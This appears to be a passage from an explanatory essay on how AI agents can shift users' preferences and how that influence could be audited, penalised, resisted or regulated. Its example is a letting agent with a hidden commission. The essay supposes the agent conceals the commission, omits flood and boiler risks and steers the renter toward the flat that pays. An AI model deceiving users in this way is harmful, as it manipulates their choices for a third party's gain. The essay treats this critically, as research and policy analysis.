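The agent mentions the incinerator just as often with no commission as with a commission on B. The commission on B makes the agent mention the flood plain 4 times instead of 75. Comparing only the two commissions would wrongly suggest that the commission on B caused the remark about the incinerator. An operator who responded by deleting that remark would leave the user even less well informed.

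Small differences could come from chance or from the wording of the request. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) tests whether information about a user's identity changes a language model's recommendations, and counts a change only if it is larger than the change from rewording the prompt without altering its meaning. The auditor could likewise leave the commission on flat B and replace "cheap and close to work" with "low rent and a short commute". If mentions of the flood plain then rise only from 4 to 9, the wording can't explain a fall from 75 to 4.

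This audit works best when the incentive is in the agent's instructions. If the developer trained the agent by rewarding it for leasing flats that pay a commission, changing the instructions may have no effect. The auditor would then need to compare versions of the model trained with different commissions, and few people outside the company could do that.

The audit can also miss biases unrelated to the commission. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) finds that language models have hidden preferences for particular sources, which can sometimes completely override the content. Simple instructions often fail to remove these preferences. The results for the two commissions will match if an agent favours listings from a well-known developer whichever flat pays, or if it fails to mention a dangerous boiler under either commission.

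Counting mentions also ignores emphasis. A passing reference to an incinerator and a paragraph about coughing children each count once, so the auditor should compare the length, order and tone of the remarks as well. Even then, the audit measures only what the agent does. Measuring how much weight its remarks add to an attribute would require an experiment with people.

### Penalties for shifting preferences

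Another approach is to estimate how far a system moves people's preferences and penalise it for moving them too far. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of this for recommenders, the software that chooses what people see in an online feed. The researchers train a model on records of people's past choices, then use it to predict how a new recommender would change those people's preferences. Designers could check a recommender this way before releasing it.

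The predictions need a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues use "safe shifts", changes in preference that they trust not to be particularly harmful. The crudest option is to count only a person's initial preferences as safe. Another is to count as safe the changes that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, which approximates having no recommender.

To measure the distance from a safe shift, they take each item the person chooses, subtract its value under the safe preferences from its value under the preferences the recommender produced, and add up the differences. Suppose the agent's remark raises the weight on pollution to 0.2, when it would have been 0.1 under the safe shift. Flat B is worth 66 at a weight of 0.2 and 63 at 0.1, so the distance is 3 points. But at a weight of 0.1, flat A is worth 6.5 points more than flat B. The measure ignores the flat the user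 gave up, so it can understate the harm for a single choice like this one.

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users. A recommender that used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, to increase long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards one spot. A recommender that took only the next choice into account did so less. On their measure, the long-term recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the short-term one, which scored 40 per cent worse than one penalised for causing unsafe shifts. The penalised recommender had an advantage because its training targeted the kind of shift the measure detects. The result shows that the penalty can work in a simulation, but not that it would protect real people. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

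### Bounded influence and the choice of baseline

Kanwal and Tran propose a related limit, which they call bounded influence. It compares a person's expected preferences under an agent with their expected preferences under a baseline, meaning some other way the interaction could have gone. At each step t, the gap is

Δ(t) = d(E_agent[θₜ], E_baseline[θₜ])

Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences at step t, E for the average over the ways the interaction might go, and d for a measure of distance. The agent has to keep the sum of the gaps within a budget and each gap below a cap.

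Suppose the weight on pollution would stay at 0 under the baseline, but is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 over four turns with the agent. The gaps add up to 0.5, so the agent stays within a budget of 0.6. But the gaps of 0.2 on the third and fourth turns exceed a cap of 0.15.

Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures the distance from the baseline at each step. A cap of 0.15 would therefore allow a sudden jump to 0.14 but not a rise to 0.16 over a year. To limit speed, the formula would also have to compare each distance with the previous one.

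Averaging creates another loophole. An agent could make pollution sound serious when it counts against flat A and trivial when it counts against flat B. An average over both kinds of conversation could then show no gap, because the two effects cancel out. Anyone enforcing the limit would therefore need to calculate the gap separately for each kind.

The hardest part is choosing the baseline. Suppose the agent's remark leads a user to give pollution a weight of 0.2, and that the other approaches would have produced these weights:

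| Baseline | Weight under the baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that never mentions pollution | 0 | 0.2 |
| A plain table of both flats' distances | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| A good adviser with no commission | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The remark influences the user a lot compared with silence and adds little compared with the table, but it does less than the good adviser would. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, while a teaching system might be better compared with a human tutor. They also note that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction. Measured against that baseline, an agent in the flat example that says nothing about the leaking boiler would have no influence.

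Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. They sketch bounded influence mathematically but have not tested it.

Carroll's later work, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), suggests that the difficulty goes beyond choosing a baseline. It compares eight ways to define alignment, the goal of making AI systems act as people want, when those systems can change what people want. Each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious rule, which Kanwal and Tran discuss, allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. The renter prefers flat A with no weight on pollution and flat B with a weight of 0.3. The agent therefore could not make a remark that leads them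 to take flat B, because that result is worse by the first set of preferences.

### Writing down criteria before the search

Users can write down what matters to them before talking to an agent. The list will probably be incomplete, since people tend to leave out many of their own objectives, but it makes any attribute the agent adds easy to spot. If users also weight each attribute, they can check later whether the conversation changed those weights.

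Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, tested a related technique. Before people saw the options, they read about the levels each attribute could take, such as canvas, nylon, polyester or rubber for a backpack's material. Carlson and Bond expected people to form opinions about these levels straight away, such as "I don't like nylon", and to rely on those opinions later instead of on irrelevant features of the choice.

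In their first study, 68 students chose between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one. Pictures of dollar bills or clouds in the corners of the page served as reminders of price or comfort. Among students who hadn't read about the levels, 46.7 per cent chose the cheaper backpack after seeing dollar bills and 11.1 per cent after seeing clouds. Among those who had, the figures were 7.1 and 28.6 per cent, but this reversed difference wasn't statistically significant.

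The first result conceptually replicates Mandel and Johnson's experiment with web page backgrounds, so their experiment has more support than the atlas of replications suggests. But the study averaged only 17 students per group, and a gap of 36 points is surprisingly large for pictures in the corner of a page.

Two more studies looked at other irrelevant influences. In one, people chose between a moderate holiday destination and a more extreme one, either by keeping one booking or by cancelling the other. Without prior exposure to the levels, the shares preferring the moderate destination were 64.2 and 44.1 per cent. With prior exposure, they were 63.6 and 60.4 per cent. The other study tested the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Among people without prior exposure, the decoy raised the better hotel's share from 55.2 to 79.2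 per cent. Among people with prior exposure, the share was 82.1 per cent without the decoy and 75.0 per cent with it.

The last study comes closest to testing what happens when people write their own criteria. Some participants listed the characteristics of a hotel's location, pool and services that might affect their decision. A decoy raised the better hotel's share from 56.3 to 76.4 per cent among those who wrote nothing, but only from 58.1 to 60.8 per cent among those who wrote lists. The lists didn't change how important people considered each attribute, so they seem to have reduced the decoy's effect by settling people's opinions about particular features.

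Across the four studies, Carlson and Bond found a significant effect without the technique and no significant effect with it. That is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the two effects differ. They also studied influences that people had no good reason to follow, whereas a renter has good reason to consider pollution. A renter who has already thought about rent and commute may still have no opinion about fine particles when the agent mentions them.

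A renter could adapt the technique by writing their own list, reading a general guide to how flats differ, and then setting the weights, all before seeing any listings. The guide should come from someone other than the letting agent, who could leave out flood risk. If the renter gives pollution a weight of 0.1 and later comes to prefer flat B, they can ask what made pollution seem more important. They may have learned something about incinerators that justifies the change.

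### Training people to resist

Another option is to teach people how language models work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose between replies to earn a reward. The tutorial also includes examples of persuasive and manipulative messages.

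The researchers analysed results from 274 people in the United States. Some used LLMimic, while the others watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to an agent that either asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them without a specific cause, or recommended hotels and prioritised some as "Featured".

| Task | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
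|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money with no specific cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All tasks | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 65 per cent), after adjustment for differences in people's backgrounds. The hotel task is most like choosing a flat, but its result was not significant on its own.

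The tutorial reduced charitable donations about as often as it reduced payments to the agent with no cause. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may build general resistance instead of teaching people to tell good persuasion from bad. A renter with that resistance might ignore both a paid remark about the incinerator and an honest warning about the boiler.

It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores didn't predict who resisted persuasion. It didn't lower trust in AI more than the video did. People who had used LLMimic spent an average of 9.5 minutes with the hotel agent instead of 7, so they may have examined the options more carefully. They also rated that agent as more truthful. No real money changed hands, and the researchers measured the effect only once, soon after the tutorial.

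### Asking another agent

A user could instead ask a second agent, with no commission on either flat, to check the first one's advice. The user might ask what the first agent left out about flat B, and the answer could mention the flood plain. BIT tested whether AI advice reduces several common biases in a study of 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States.

In one scenario, people had booked a hotel meeting room and then learned of a better room that was free. Those who had paid a large nonrefundable fee for the hotel room were more likely to keep it than those who had paid a small one. The difference was 29 percentage points without AI help and 16 among people who had to consult an AI adviser. Consulting the adviser also reduced the effect of a starting number on people's estimates of births from about 24,000 to 2,000.

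However, the adviser made the decoy effect worse. When people chose between two magazine subscriptions, it could treat the more expensive one as a trick to influence their sense of price. When BIT added an inferior subscription at the same high price, the adviser recognised it as a decoy but still called the original expensive subscription the logical choice. A second agent may therefore recognise how someone is trying to influence the user and still give advice that helps the attempt succeed.

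The benefits didn't carry over to similar questions that people later answered without AI. The groups also became less comparable, because only 70 per cent of those who had to use the adviser finished, compared with 94 per cent of those without it. BIT didn't test advice about an attribute raised by another agent, so the experiment only indirectly supports asking a second agent.

### What EU law covers

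Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so an operator can break the rule without intending to.

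The European Commission explains in its February 2025 guidelines that all these conditions must be met at the same time. It distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The guidelines are not binding, and courts ultimately decide what the article means.

An honest remark about the incinerator would be lawful under this article. An agent that pretends to be neutral, hides its commission and doesn't mention the flood plain might be using a deceptive technique. But if the user only ends up with a slightly longer commute than they would have chosen, the harm is probably too small for the article to apply. The case would be stronger if a flood destroyed the user's belongings, or if the agent had concealed a dangerous boiler. If the user was better off in flat B, there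 would be no harm, however deceptive the agent had been.

EU consumer law applies to more ordinary cases. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from leaving out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the commercial purpose of a practice can also be a misleading omission when that purpose isn't clear from the context. The directive covers property and doesn't require significant harm. A letting company whose agent hides its commission and the flood risk is therefore more likely to break this law than the AI Act.

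Enforcing the directive could still be difficult. The user may never find out what the agent left out, and a regulator would need records of many conversations to see a pattern. The directive applies only to traders, so it may not cover a private landlord who lets out a single flat.

A later amendment requires traders that show search results to disclose paid advertisements and payments for a higher ranking. It is less clear how that rule applies when a company pays for a question instead of a place in the results. In November 2024, for example, the search company Perplexity announced that it would test sponsored follow-up questions beneath its answers. It promised to label the questions and to write the answers itself, without letting advertisers edit them. But a sponsored question can steer a user before anyone answers it. "How clean is the air near your new home?" makes the renter think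 about pollution, even if the company that benefits has no influence on the answer.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and unfair personalisation online. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal will impose no duties until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a law.

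### Should the rules go further?

In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) criticised early drafts of the AI Act for focusing on subliminal techniques, arguing that the greater danger comes from systems that find and exploit weaknesses in how individuals make decisions. The final version partly answers this objection by referring to manipulative and deceptive techniques. Cohen also criticised a separate ban for protecting only particular groups, such as children and people with disabilities. The final version of that ban adds people in difficult social or economic situations, but it still doesn't clearly cover an agent that discovers that a particular renter panics about air quality.

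*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, also written about a draft, argues that small changes in behaviour can gradually change what people want. A system learns from a user's choices, uses them to influence later choices and then learns from those. A letting agent that mentions clean air in every conversation for a year could make a renter care about it more, even if no single remark changed a decision. The article calls for lawmakers to count lost time and lost autonomy as harms, and to require informed consent for experiments that materially alter people's behaviour. An operator would then need renters' consent to test hundreds of remarks on them and keep the ones that led people to rent flat B.

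Article 5(1)(a) is still hard to apply to gradual change, because it covers only cases where the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. After a year of conversations, it may be impossible to tell what the renter would have chosen without them.

That uncertainty is also a reason not to ban every unwanted change in preference. Without an agreed baseline, a company couldn't know whether it was complying, and the easiest way to avoid liability might be to instruct its agent never to raise anything the user hadn't mentioned. Renters would then lose warnings about floods and boilers along with the paid remarks. A consent rule for experiments could similarly hinder honest companies, which need to test which explanations help people understand fine particles. Regulators could avoid much of this by requiring companies to disclose commissions and keep records that auditors can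 check, since neither requirement depends on deciding how much a renter should care about clean air.
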